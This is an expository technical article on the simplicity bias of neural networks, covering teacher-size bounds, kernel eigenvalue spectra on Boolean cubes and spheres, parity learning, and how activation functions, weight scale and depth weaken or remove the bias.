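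They also calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound on the student's error to match the errors of real networks on ImageNet. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier with about 30% error, the teacher could have at most an eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights. For the larger ResNet50, with 25% error, the teacher could have at most a twentieth as many, or about 159,000 weights. Nobody knows whether teachers this small exist, and training a small network directly might fail to find one even if one exists.

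A version of the proof for continuous weights covers networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that no training example lies too close to a boundary where one of the teacher's units, or its final output, changes sign. Small changes to the weights then leave all the training labels the same, and the result depends on the width of this margin instead of on Q. But the student now has to match the teacher only on the training examples, so the result is again a probability for a finite list of inputs. With Gaussian inputs, Buzaglo and colleagues found margins close to the limits of numerical precision, which made the result no better than the one for rounded weights.

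*Deep lifts* needs no margin because it allows a tolerance in the outputs, and its proof contains a quantity that works like Q. Suppose the weights and the ten inputs all lie between −1 and 1, the large network is ten layers deep, and the teacher is ten units wide and three layers deep. At a tolerance of 0.01, the proof's general formula treats each fixed weight as if it had up to 104 bits. This figure is high because it allows for the worst case, and the bound is better for teachers that are less sensitive to small changes in their weights.

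Real datasets also contain wrong labels, and then no small teacher fits every example. *Deep lifts* handles this by adding a narrow spike to the teacher at each wrongly labelled example. If there are few wrong labels, the enlarged teacher is still small, and enough weight settings reproduce it for the proof to work. The proof uses the spikes only to show that enough suitable weight settings exist, so a random network that fits the wrong labels need not contain them. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves a related result for networks of on-off units with rounded weights. Its networks must have at least 16 layers, and fitting noisy labels raises their error without making them useless.

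### Which functions count as simple

| Method | What becomes finite | What the probability depends on | What counts as simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of inputs | the number of labellings | the chosen inputs, the architecture and the weight distribution | few inputs near a class boundary, if one uses the CSR |
| Tolerance around a network | the precision of the description | the tolerance, the test inputs and the measure of distance | the weights can vary a lot without changing the behaviour |
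| Rounded weights | the number of networks | the number of values per weight and the architecture | a small network of the same kind can compute the function |

Parity can be very complex by one of these notions and simple by another. Its CSR on bit strings is as high as possible, because every string has a neighbour with the opposite output, but a small network can compute it. For 20-bit strings, 20 hidden ReLUs are enough. Each adds up the input bits and starts to respond at a different total, and the output weights alternate in sign, so the result goes up and down as the total rises.

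A student with 100 hidden units and bias terms, whose weights are whole numbers from −32 to 31, can copy the parity network by fixing 521 of its weights and bias terms at six bits each. Random weights therefore compute parity with a probability of at least 2^−3126, or about 10^−941. A function chosen uniformly from all functions of 20 bits would be parity with a probability of about 10^−315,653. Buzaglo and colleagues' error bound implies that a learner that drew random weights until they fitted about 22,000 of the roughly one million strings would probably get at least 90% of all strings right, though it might need about 10^941 draws.

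This is consistent with De Palma and colleagues' result that the probability of a random network computing parity shrinks exponentially with the number of bits. Random networks compute parity much less often than functions that ignore small changes in the input, but much more often than a typical function of 20 bits.

Of the three notions, having a small teacher is the closest to Kolmogorov complexity. Listing the teacher's weights describes the function, so a small teacher with rounded weights guarantees a short description. A function with a short description may still need a large teacher, because a short program can run the same step many times, while an ordinary network needs separate units or layers for each repetition.

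On continuous inputs, the size of the teacher a function needs is also related to its smoothness. *Deep lifts* applies its theorem to functions of p inputs with β bounded derivatives, using known results on how large a network must be to approximate them. For a tolerance τ, the required size grows roughly as τ^(−p/β). With ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, this factor is 10^10 for functions with one bounded derivative and 10 for functions with ten. A function with few bounded derivatives can still have a small teacher if it has other structure that a network can use. For example, a small ReLU network can compute a function with sharp corners.

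## The spectral version on the cube, the sphere and the Gaussian

Yang and Salman replaced counting with a calculation that works the same way on finite and uncountable domains. They split the output of a very wide random network into fixed patterns and calculated the average size of each. The calculation uses only the conjugate kernel, so it doesn't depend on the same function appearing more than once.

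### A random network as a sum of patterns

The patterns are the kernel's eigenfunctions. A function u is an eigenfunction of the kernel K, with eigenvalue λ, if averaging K(x, y)u(y) over all inputs y gives λu(x) for every x. The average depends on a probability distribution over the inputs, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. We can choose the eigenfunctions so that the square of each one averages 1 and the product of any two different ones averages 0.

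Before the threshold, an infinitely wide random network computes

f(x) = √λ₁ ω₁ u₁(x) + √λ₂ ω₂ u₂(x) + …,

where the ωs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Drawing new weights changes the ωs but not the patterns or the eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is therefore the expected squared size of its pattern. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than all the others together, nearly every random network computes something close to a multiple of u₁.

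The kernel itself comes from a formula that goes through the network layer by layer. Suppose there are d inputs, the weights into each layer have variance σ_w² divided by the number of incoming signals, and the bias terms have variance σ_b². The weighted sums in the first layer have the covariance

Σ¹(x, x′) = σ_w² ⟨x, x′⟩/d + σ_b²,

where ⟨x, x′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For each later layer l,

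Σˡ(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(z)φ(z′)] + σ_b².

Here φ is the activation function, E is the average, and z and z′ are Gaussian numbers with the variances and covariance that Σˡ⁻¹ gives for x and x′. The last layer's Σ is the conjugate kernel. It describes the network before training and also governs training if only the last layer's weights change.

If all the layers train, the neural tangent kernel takes over. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights, and this kernel measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. It starts from Θ¹ = Σ¹ and continues with

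Θˡ(x, x′) = Σˡ(x, x′) + σ_w² Θˡ⁻¹(x, x′) E[φ′(z)φ′(z′)],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The first term comes from the weights of layer l, and the second from the weights of earlier layers, whose effect has to pass through the activation function.

On the cube {±1}^d and on a sphere of radius √d, all inputs have the same length, so both kernels depend only on t = ⟨x, x′⟩/d, the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. We can therefore write each as Φ(t).

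### Three bits by hand

On the cube, the patterns are products of input coordinates: the constant 1, single coordinates such as x₁, pairs such as x₁x₂, and so on up to the product of all d. The degree of a pattern is the number of coordinates in it. Every function on the cube is a sum of these 2^d products in exactly one way. Yang and Salman prove that they are eigenfunctions of every kernel of this kind, and that all patterns of degree k have the same eigenvalue, μ_k. It is the average over the cube of

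x₁x₂…x_k Φ((x₁ + … + x_d)/d).

A pattern's degree is like a sound wave's frequency. Flipping one random bit changes the sign of a degree-k pattern with probability k/d, so higher-degree patterns vary more from string to string.

Take d = 3 and Φ(t) = (1 + t)²/4, which is the conjugate kernel of a network with one wide hidden layer and a certain quadratic activation function. The average of the three coordinates is 1 for one string, 1/3 for three, −1/3 for three and −1 for one. At these values Φ equals 1, 4/9, 1/9 and 0.

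| Degree | Patterns | Calculation | Eigenvalue | Fractional variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1 + 3 × 4/9 + 3 × 1/9 + 0)/8 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | (1 + 4/9 − 1/9 − 0)/8 | 1/6 | 50% |
| 2 | x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃ | (1 − 4/9 − 1/9 + 0)/8 | 1/18 | 17% |
| 3 | x₁x₂x₃ | (1 − 3 × 4/9 + 3 × 1/9 − 0)/8 | 0 | 0% |

The fractional variance of a degree is its eigenvalue times its number of patterns, divided by the total over all degrees. Here the total is Φ(1) = 1, the variance of the output at any single input. Degree 1 has the largest share because it has three patterns, although the constant has the largest eigenvalue.

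These shares describe the output before the threshold is applied, and the threshold can add higher degrees. The majority function of three bits is the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and it equals ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). A quarter of its variance has degree 3, although the sum inside the threshold has only degree 1. The example network can compute majority but not the parity function x₁x₂x₃. To compute parity, its output before the threshold would need the same sign as x₁x₂x₃ on all eight strings, so the product of that output and x₁x₂x₃ would have a positive average. But that average is zero, because the output has no part of degree 3.

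### The same limit on three domains

On a sphere, the patterns are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials restricted to the sphere and grouped by degree. On a circle, they are ordinary sine and cosine waves. A Gaussian input has a random length and a direction that is uniform on the sphere. In 128 dimensions, the length typically varies by about 6%, so Gaussian inputs lie close to a sphere.

Yang and Salman's Theorem 3.1 makes the comparison precise for fully connected networks whose activation function grows no faster than a polynomial. For any fixed degree k, as the number of dimensions d grows,

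d^k × (eigenvalue for degree k) → Φ⁽ᵏ⁾(0),

where Φ⁽ᵏ⁾(0) is the kth derivative of Φ at zero. The limit is the same on the cube, the sphere and the standard Gaussian. (For the Gaussian, Φ is the kernel for two inputs of typical length.)

On the cube, the derivative comes from the power series of Φ. If we multiply out the term in t^k, the product x₁x₂…x_k appears k! times, each time divided by d^k. The coefficient of t^k is Φ⁽ᵏ⁾(0)/k!, so the pattern's eigenvalue is Φ⁽ᵏ⁾(0)/d^k plus contributions from higher powers, which are smaller by a factor of about d.

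For the example kernel, the cube's eigenvalues in d dimensions are 1/4 + 1/(4d), 1/(2d) and 1/(2d²) for degrees 0, 1 and 2. When multiplied by 1, d and d², they tend to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which are Φ(0), Φ′(0) and Φ″(0). The sphere has the same eigenvalues for degrees 0 and 1, but its eigenvalue for degree 2 is 1/(2d(d + 2)). Multiplying this by d² gives 0.30 in three dimensions and 0.49 in 128. The sphere also has more patterns of degree 2, because squares such as x₁² are not constant on it. In three dimensions it has five and the cube has three, but the total share of degree 2 is 17% on both. With Gaussian inputs, a kernel that depends only on the angle has the same eigenvalues as on the sphere, since a Gaussian vector's length is independent of its direction.

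The theorem holds for a fixed degree as d grows, so it does not cover the parity of all d bits, which has degree d. Yang and Salman argue that only low degrees matter in practice. In 128 dimensions there are 275,584,033 patterns of degree 5 or less on the cube, and detecting the eigenvalue for degree 6 would take at least that many examples, while ImageNet has only about 15 million images. Training sets are therefore too small to reveal differences between the domains at high degrees, but a target function can still have a high degree.

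There are about d^k/k! patterns of degree k, so in high dimensions the fractional variance tends to the coefficient of t^k in Φ, divided by Φ(1). The following shares are for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, and they don't depend on the variance of the weights.

| Degree | Conjugate kernel | Neural tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 23.9% |
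| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 and above | 0.9% | 6.9% |

The neural tangent kernel gives more weight to higher degrees. Yang and Salman found the same tendency across many depths and weight variances. They tested it by training networks of width 1000 on polynomials of known degree in 128 dimensions. Training all the layers generally worked better than training only the last one, except when the target was constant. The results were similar on the cube, the sphere and the Gaussian. In a related test on the cube, a larger fractional variance for the target's degree generally went with a lower error, but the exact relationship depended on the degree and on which layers they trained. Yang and Salman call fractional variance a rough indicator.

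The zero for degree 3 comes from the architecture. A ReLU is the average of z and |z|, so a single hidden layer without bias terms produces a linear function plus an even one, which gives x and −x the same value. It therefore can't represent a pattern of degree 3, 5 or 7 on any of the three domains. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) confirms in experiments that shallow networks without bias terms fail to learn such functions.

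### A weak ordering of the degrees

One preference for low degree holds for every fully connected network on the cube, at least in the limit of infinite width. Yang and Salman prove that both kernels satisfy

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ ….

It is enough to prove the result for each power t^r separately, because Φ is a power series with no negative coefficients for any activation function. Multiplying out ((x₁ + … + x_d)/d)^r gives d^r products of r coordinates, in which repeated coordinates cancel in pairs because each xᵢ² = 1. A pattern's eigenvalue for t^r is the share of these products that reduce to it.

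Yang and Salman finish the proof by induction on d, but one can also pair up the products directly, as the example of x₁ and x₁x₂x₃ shows. In any product that contains x₂ or x₃, replacing the first factor that is one of these two with the other turns a product that reduces to x₁ into one that reduces to x₁x₂x₃, and vice versa. The products that contain neither x₂ nor x₃ are unpaired, and they can reduce to x₁ but not to x₁x₂x₃. So the eigenvalue of x₁ is at least as large as that of x₁x₂x₃. The same argument works whenever one pattern consists of another plus two extra coordinates.

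No such rule connects even degrees with odd ones. If the activation function is odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z), and the network has no bias terms, then negating the input negates the output. The eigenvalues for even degrees are then all zero, including the one for the constant function, but the eigenvalue for x₁ is nonzero.

The ordering is also weak because it allows equality. It isn't specific to neural networks, since the proof uses only the power series. It also holds for the Gaussian kernel, a standard machine learning tool that depends on the distance between two inputs. On the sphere, the series that Yang and Salman use for the eigenvalues implies the same ordering, because each power of t adds less to degree k + 2 than to degree k.

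### Why the eigenvalues must fall on a sphere

On the cube, unlike on the sphere, the eigenvalues can all be equal. Counted once for each pattern, they add up to Φ(1). The cube of seven-bit strings has 128 patterns, so each eigenvalue can be Φ(1)/128. The outputs at different strings are then independent, and after the threshold all 2^128 functions are equally likely. Deep networks with the S-shaped erf activation function can come close to this, apart from a symmetry between x and −x.

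An equal split is impossible on a sphere because there are infinitely many patterns. If each had the same positive eigenvalue, the total would be infinite, but for a continuous kernel the total is Φ(1), which is finite. At most 100 patterns can each have 1% or more of the total, and the eigenvalues must tend to zero. The same holds for Gaussian inputs if the output has finite average variance.

Every continuous kernel on a sphere has eigenvalues with a finite total, including kernels that would be useless for learning, so the finite total doesn't prove that simplicity bias is stronger on continuous inputs. On a circle, for example, a kernel can fall off with the angle between two points like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001 radians. The wave that goes up and down k times around the circle then has an eigenvalue proportional to exp(−(0.001k)²/2). This is 99.5% of the constant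 function's eigenvalue at k = 100, and doesn't drop to 0.0004% until k = 5000. A random function from this kernel is almost as rough as noise, and a learner that used it could predict hardly anything beyond a few thousandths of a radian from a training example. Generalisation depends on how early and how fast the eigenvalues fall, and the finite total doesn't determine either.

### Parity and the meaning of degree

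Degree and program length measure different kinds of simplicity. The parity of all d bits is the single pattern with the highest degree, yet a short loop can compute it for any d. Conversely, the sum of all 8,128 products of two coordinates in 128 dimensions, each with a random plus or minus sign, has degree 2 but takes about 8,000 bits to describe.

The ordering theorem has consequences for learning parity. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) studied kernel regression. With the neural tangent kernel, this gives the average prediction of very wide networks trained to convergence. They define the learnability of a pattern as the share of it that the learner recovers when that pattern is the target. Learnability lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for patterns with larger eigenvalues. They prove that with n training examples, the learnabilities of all patterns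 add up to at most n.

On 20-bit strings, half of the 2^20 patterns, or 524,288, have even degree. Parity is one of them, and by the ordering theorem it has the smallest eigenvalue in this group, so its learnability is at most n/524,288. With 22,000 examples that is about 4%, and the mean squared error is at least 92% of the error from always predicting zero. To reduce the error to a quarter of that baseline, the learner needs at least 262,144 examples, a quarter of all the strings. This minimum doubles with each additional bit.

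This does not contradict the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues, by which about 22,000 strings are enough for a learner that draws random networks until one fits. Their learner uses a single finite network with rounded weights, while kernel regression averages over infinitely wide networks. Their guarantee weakens with each additional hidden unit and disappears at infinite width. The spectral analysis can therefore miss solutions that use only a few units of a finite network.

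Gradient descent doesn't easily find these solutions either. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) describes deep networks with weights set by hand to compute the parity of 16 to 128 bits through a tree of XOR gates. Training restored the correct function after the weights were randomly changed by a small amount, but failed after a larger change. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent with added noise fails on every parity function above some minimum size. Older theorems showed only that each algorithm fails to learn some parity function, which might not be the parity of all the bits.

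Very small cases can be exceptions. Mingard and colleagues report in their work on an inbuilt Occam's razor that a network generalised well on seven-bit parity after training on 100 of the 128 strings. This is consistent with the limit for kernel regression, which rules nothing out above 64 examples.

### Which patterns a network learns first

Eigenvalues also determine the order in which a very wide network learns patterns. Suppose we train only the last layer of the three-bit example network, using all eight strings. Each gradient descent step multiplies the remaining error in a pattern by 1 − 2αλ, where α is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. With α = 1/2, the factor is 2/3 for the constant, 5/6 for single coordinates and 17/18 for pairs. Reducing the error to 1% takes 12 steps for the constant, 26 for a single coordinate and 81 for a pair. The error in parity never shrinks,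 because its eigenvalue is zero.

Researchers had already observed this kind of ordering in finite networks. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. For inputs on a circle, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* reports that the time to learn frequency k grows as k².

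When Rahaman and colleagues added small random changes to a trained network's weights, the network lost its high frequencies before its low ones. Functions with strong high frequencies therefore seem to need more precisely tuned weights, which would give them a smaller share of weight space and so a lower prior probability. In another experiment, they added noise to the labels of MNIST images. Low-frequency noise harmed the network's best performance on held-out images, but high-frequency noise did little damage because the network learned the true labels first.

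*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near examples of each class. Lower frequencies are therefore not always better in image classifiers, and a single measure of frequency for the whole domain would hide the difference between regions.

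### Data without symmetry

The patterns are simple products or waves only because the cube, the sphere and the standard Gaussian are so symmetric. With other data, the same kernel has different eigenfunctions, and those with large eigenvalues need not be smooth or useful. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) gives an example in which the input features are waves whose frequencies cluster around some value, and the network learns frequencies near that value before lower ones. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the data are handwritten digits with an added patch that helps predict the label. The features with the largest eigenvalues depended on the patch, so the network learned to rely on the patch first.

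Networks do not always learn frequencies in order. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) studies networks that take a function as input and return another. In some of them, each eigenvector mixes many frequencies, and the error falls at the same rate at all but the lowest frequencies.

For ordinary images, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, propose a formula that needs only the variance of the data in each direction. They split the data into principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another, and call the variance along the ith direction γᵢ. The approximate eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials, the natural counterpart of powers for Gaussian data. A polynomial of total degree k that uses the ith direction αᵢ times has the eigenvalue

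λ ≈ c_k γ₁^α₁ γ₂^α₂ …,

where c_k depends only on the kernel. If all d directions have variance 1/d, this becomes c_k/d^k, in agreement with Yang and Salman's theorem.

When the variances differ, degree alone does not determine the order. Suppose one direction has 10% of the total variance and another has 0.01%, and c₁ and c₂ are equal, as in the three-bit example. The eigenvalue of the quadratic pattern in the first direction is proportional to 0.1², or 0.01, and that of the linear pattern in the second is proportional to 0.0001. The quadratic pattern comes first because its eigenvalue is 100 times larger.

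Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. It was accurate enough on CIFAR-5m (a much larger version of CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers and ImageNet to predict how the error of kernel regression falls as the training set grows. It fails if c_k falls too slowly with k or, for some kernels, if a few directions have most of the variance. It works less well on MNIST and tables of measurements, which are further from Gaussian.

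Another limitation is that the kernel stays fixed during training in the infinite-width theory, so the network can't learn which inputs matter. The product of four particular bits out of 128 is one of 10,668,000 patterns of degree 4, all with the same eigenvalue. By Simon and colleagues' rule, a million examples recover at most 9.4% of any one of them. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves a similar result for data in clusters. If the number of examples grows as a fixed power of the number of dimensions, kernels that depend only on lengths and angles recover almost nothing of the parts of the target whose degree is higher than that power.

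Finite width alone seems to be less of a problem. Simon and colleagues found that their kernel formulas agreed well with results from networks of width 500, and in one experiment even of width 20. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs and CIFAR-5m images, in a regime where the networks learn new features. The networks learned Hermite polynomials in the order the eigenvalues predict, but the training time grew as 1/√λ instead of the 1/λ expected from a fixed kernel. A pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, rather than the 100 times expected from a fixed kernel.

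## Network settings that weaken or remove the bias

Yang and Salman's ordering allows the eigenvalues to be equal, so it does not guarantee that a network prefers simple functions. The strength of any such preference depends on the network's activation function, the size of its weights and its depth.

### Ten thousand random networks with erf units

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the bias only in ReLU networks. Yang and Salman repeated the seven-bit experiment with 10,000 random networks per setting and added networks with erf units. They kept the original layer sizes but used strings of −1s and 1s as inputs.

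With ReLUs, more than 10% of the draws produced the same function. With erf units, repeats became rarer as the weight variance rose, and at a variance of 4 all 10,000 draws produced different functions.

The conjugate kernel explains both results. In the ReLU network, whose weights and bias terms had variance 2, the constant pattern accounts for about 84% of the output's variance and the seven single coordinates for about 13%. Before the threshold, a typical output is therefore a large constant plus a small part that varies with the input, and the threshold often removes that variation completely.

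An erf network without bias terms computes an odd function, so it has no constant term or other even-degree terms. At a weight variance of 4, the degree-1 terms, one for each of the seven input coordinates, account for about 77% of the function's variance, and higher odd degrees account for the rest. The seven coordinates contribute equally on average, but their proportions differ with each random draw of the weights, so the same function rarely appears twice.

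This network still favours functions that are close to a weighted vote of the input bits, despite the lack of repeats. If all odd functions were equally likely, the single coordinates would account for only 7/64 (11%) of the variance, instead of 77%. A function with a prior probability of one in 10,000 would probably not appear twice in the sample, yet it would be about 2 × 10^15 times as probable as under a uniform choice among odd functions.

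At 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, the bias disappears. All the eigenvalues for odd degrees are equal, so the outputs at different strings are independent, except that each string and its negation get opposite outputs. The 128 strings form 64 such pairs, and after the threshold each of the 2^64 odd functions is equally likely. Yang and Salman derived this result from the kernel of an infinitely wide network. Counting how often each function appears among sampled networks could hardly confirm it, because there are about 1.8 × 10^19 odd functions.

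The original experiment used strings of 0s and 1s. Switching to these inputs has the same effect as adding a bias term at the first layer and shrinking its weights, so it should strengthen the preference for low degrees. Yang and Salman repeated their tests on these strings and found the same pattern. The ReLU network strongly favoured certain functions, the erf networks did so less as the weight variance grew, and the deep erf network showed no bias.

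### Ordered and chaotic regimes

Depth has such a large effect because every layer changes the correlation between two inputs in much the same way. Suppose the weighted sums for two similar inputs have a correlation of 1 − g, where the gap g is small. The next layer multiplies this gap by some factor. The network is in the ordered regime if the factor is below 1, which makes similar inputs more correlated, and in the chaotic regime if it is above 1, which makes them less correlated.

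For S-shaped activation functions such as erf and tanh, the factor grows with the weights. Large weights push most units towards the flat ends of the curve, and a small change in the input can then switch a unit from near −1 to near 1. In an erf network without bias terms, a layer changes the correlation c to

arcsin(2qc/(1 + 2q)) / arcsin(2q/(1 + 2q)),

where q is the variance of the weighted sums entering the units. At a weight variance of 4, q settles at about 2.5 after a few layers. Small gaps then grow by a factor of about 1.53 per layer, while correlations close to zero shrink by about 15%.

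The table gives the correlation between the outputs of very wide networks at two seven-bit strings that differ in one bit.

| Network | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf, weight and bias variance 1 (ordered) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.9996 | 1.0000 |
| ReLU, no bias terms | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| erf, weight variance 4, no bias terms (chaotic) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.004 |

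A very deep ordered network of this kind gives almost every input the same output, while a very deep chaotic one gives unrelated outputs even to neighbouring strings. ReLU networks have no chaotic regime. Rescaling a ReLU's input only rescales its output, so without bias terms the overall size of the weights does not affect the sign of the output. The factor for small gaps is exactly 1, and larger gaps slowly close. Adding bias terms only brings the inputs closer together.

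The same calculation works on continuous inputs, because it needs only the angle between two inputs. On a sphere, the 32-layer chaotic network's outputs at two points one degree apart have a correlation of about 0.11. A learner with this prior could predict very little except very close to its training examples. Chaotic weights can therefore make the preference for low degrees useless for learning on a sphere. But they cannot remove it completely the way they do on seven-bit strings, because the eigenvalues on a sphere must eventually fall.

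Yang and Salman also tested how depth affects training, and these tests could include continuous inputs. When they trained ReLU networks on polynomials in 128 dimensions, the best depth increased with the polynomial's degree. This held for inputs from the cube, the sphere and the Gaussian distribution. On MNIST and CIFAR10, they tried up to ten hidden layers. About five worked best when they trained all the layers, and one worked best when they trained only the last. More layers can therefore help a network learn complex functions, but too many make it worse.

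### Weakening the bias on purpose

Because the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is hard to change, it was hard to rule out that some other property of these networks explains why they generalise. Mingard and colleagues got around this in their 2025 work on an inbuilt Occam's razor by using tanh networks, whose bias depends on the size of the weights.

The experiment used 100 million random networks, each with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, ranged from 1 to 8 (variances from 1 to 64). At σ_w = 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. As σ_w increased, the probability of a function fell less steeply with its LZ complexity.

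They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 strings until the networks fitted every training example, repeating this from 1,000 random starts for each target. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made many more mistakes on the other 64 strings than those with σ_w = 1. The difference narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. The function that the σ_w = 1 networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas the σ_w = 8 networks typically found functions more complex than the target.

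Mingard and colleagues also trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR10 images. The networks again fitted all the training examples. Networks with larger σ_w or more layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime, made more mistakes on new images. Replacing 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels with wrong ones made the target more complex and reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased network.

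These experiments are better evidence than a correlation across targets, because they change the bias while keeping the architecture and the data the same. They do not completely isolate the bias, because SGD starts from weights drawn from the same distribution. A larger σ_w therefore also changes where training starts and how large its steps are. The experiments also cover only functions that are finite tables, either on seven-bit strings or on lists of images.

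### How steeply the prior must fall

At σ_w = 8 the network still has a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Each of these functions therefore has a probability of only about 3 × 10^−14, so even 100 million draws would probably not produce the same one twice.

The number of functions grows as 2^K with complexity K, so a prior of about 2^−K gives a nearly flat distribution over complexity. Mingard and colleagues found this distribution at σ_w = 1. At σ_w = 8, the bias was too weak because the prior fell too slowly to cancel the growth, and most random networks computed complex functions.

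A rough calculation shows how much this matters for learning. Suppose there are 2^K functions at each complexity K up to 128, and each has a prior proportional to 2^(−αK), where α sets the strength of the bias. About one function in 2^m fits m training labels by luck. The lucky functions of complexity K then have a combined weight of about

2^K × 2^(−αK) × 2^(−m) = 2^((1−α)K − m).

A target of complexity 20 has a weight of 2^(−20α), which is 2^−20 when α = 1. With the same α and 64 training examples, the lucky functions at all 128 levels have a combined weight of about 2^−57, so the target is over a hundred billion times as probable as all of them together.

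With α = 0.5, the target's weight rises to 2^−10, but the lucky functions of complexity 128 alone have a combined weight of about 1. This is about a thousand times the target's weight, even though each of these functions is 2^54 times less probable than the target. The learner would need more than 74 examples, instead of about 27, before the target became the more likely choice. With no bias, it would need to see all 128 strings.

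Mingard and colleagues tested the same idea with 100 training examples by discarding every trained network whose function was more complex than some limit. All their learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. When they raised the limit further, an unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to it, but the error of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed, because that network seldom learned complex functions even though it could express them.

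Both priors satisfy the upper bound from algorithmic information theory, so the bound does not explain why only one of them falls steeply enough. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1, so they tested only the effect of weakening it.

### Random networks on a continuous square

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effects on continuous inputs. They sampled random networks with two real-valued inputs between −1 and 1 and evaluated each on a regular grid. This turns the function into a greyscale image, which they split into waves. Their main complexity score is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by their strength.

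Nearly all the random ReLU networks had low complexity scores, at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or a bell-shaped activation function, the scores rose steeply as depth and weight size increased. Smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as the GELU used in many language models, were only slightly sensitive to these settings. Scores based on polynomials and on LZ compression gave similar results. ReLU and erf networks differ in the same way on seven-bit strings, so that difference does not come from the finite domain.

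Other parts of the architecture also mattered:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size, almost eliminated the effect of weight size.
- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth, since signals can bypass the nonlinear units.
- Gating, which multiplies two signals together, raised complexity even in ReLU networks.
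- Width made no difference.

Transformers combine several of these parts. Teney and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 and found that the sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's GELUs with ReLUs made the sequences more compressible, and using tanh or sine units instead made them less compressible.

A grid is a finite sample that misses waves too fast for its spacing, so it can understate the complexity of the networks whose outputs vary fastest. Most of these measurements also use only two input dimensions, far fewer than an image has. The gap between ReLU and the other activation functions is so large that neither limitation seems likely to reverse it.

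For comparison, Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference among frequencies up to some maximum. With random weights, its output looks like noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network is practically useless for prediction, much like a learner that chooses uniformly among Boolean functions.

They also tested whether the starting point or the architecture determines how complex a trained network becomes. They took an architecture biased towards simplicity and trained it from weights that computed a complex function. Training did not produce a complex solution. This weakens the objection that the σ_w = 8 networks do worse only because they start training from a complex function, although the experiment did not test those networks directly.

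### Tasks that need a different bias

A weaker simplicity bias can help if the target is complex. Teney and colleagues trained networks on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, with a yes-or-no label that depended on the remainder when the list's sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training examples for all three divisors, but they predicted new examples well only for 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three once the researchers tuned the scale of the signals, and the best scale was larger for the faster-changing labels. Others failed at every scale, so matching the complexity of the target is not enough.

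In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm design the activation function for each dataset. The algorithm represents the function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusts that function to improve predictions on held-out data. Each run of the inner loop starts with fresh weights, so the activation function cannot adapt to one set of weights.

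On four standard image classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the designed functions brought little or no improvement over ReLUs. When the search started from a ReLU, it produced something very close to a GELU. When it started from zero, it produced wave-like functions that worked about as well. ReLU-like functions are therefore a good choice for these tasks, but not the only one.

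The result changed when the network had to output the class as a number, such as the value of a handwritten digit, instead of choosing among ten categories. ReLU networks became less accurate, and the designed functions gave clear improvements. Teney and colleagues measured complexity by adding up how much a network's output changes along straight paths between training inputs. More complex networks were more accurate on the numerical task, but not on classification. Whether the network outputs a number or a category can therefore affect which bias is best, even for the same images and question.

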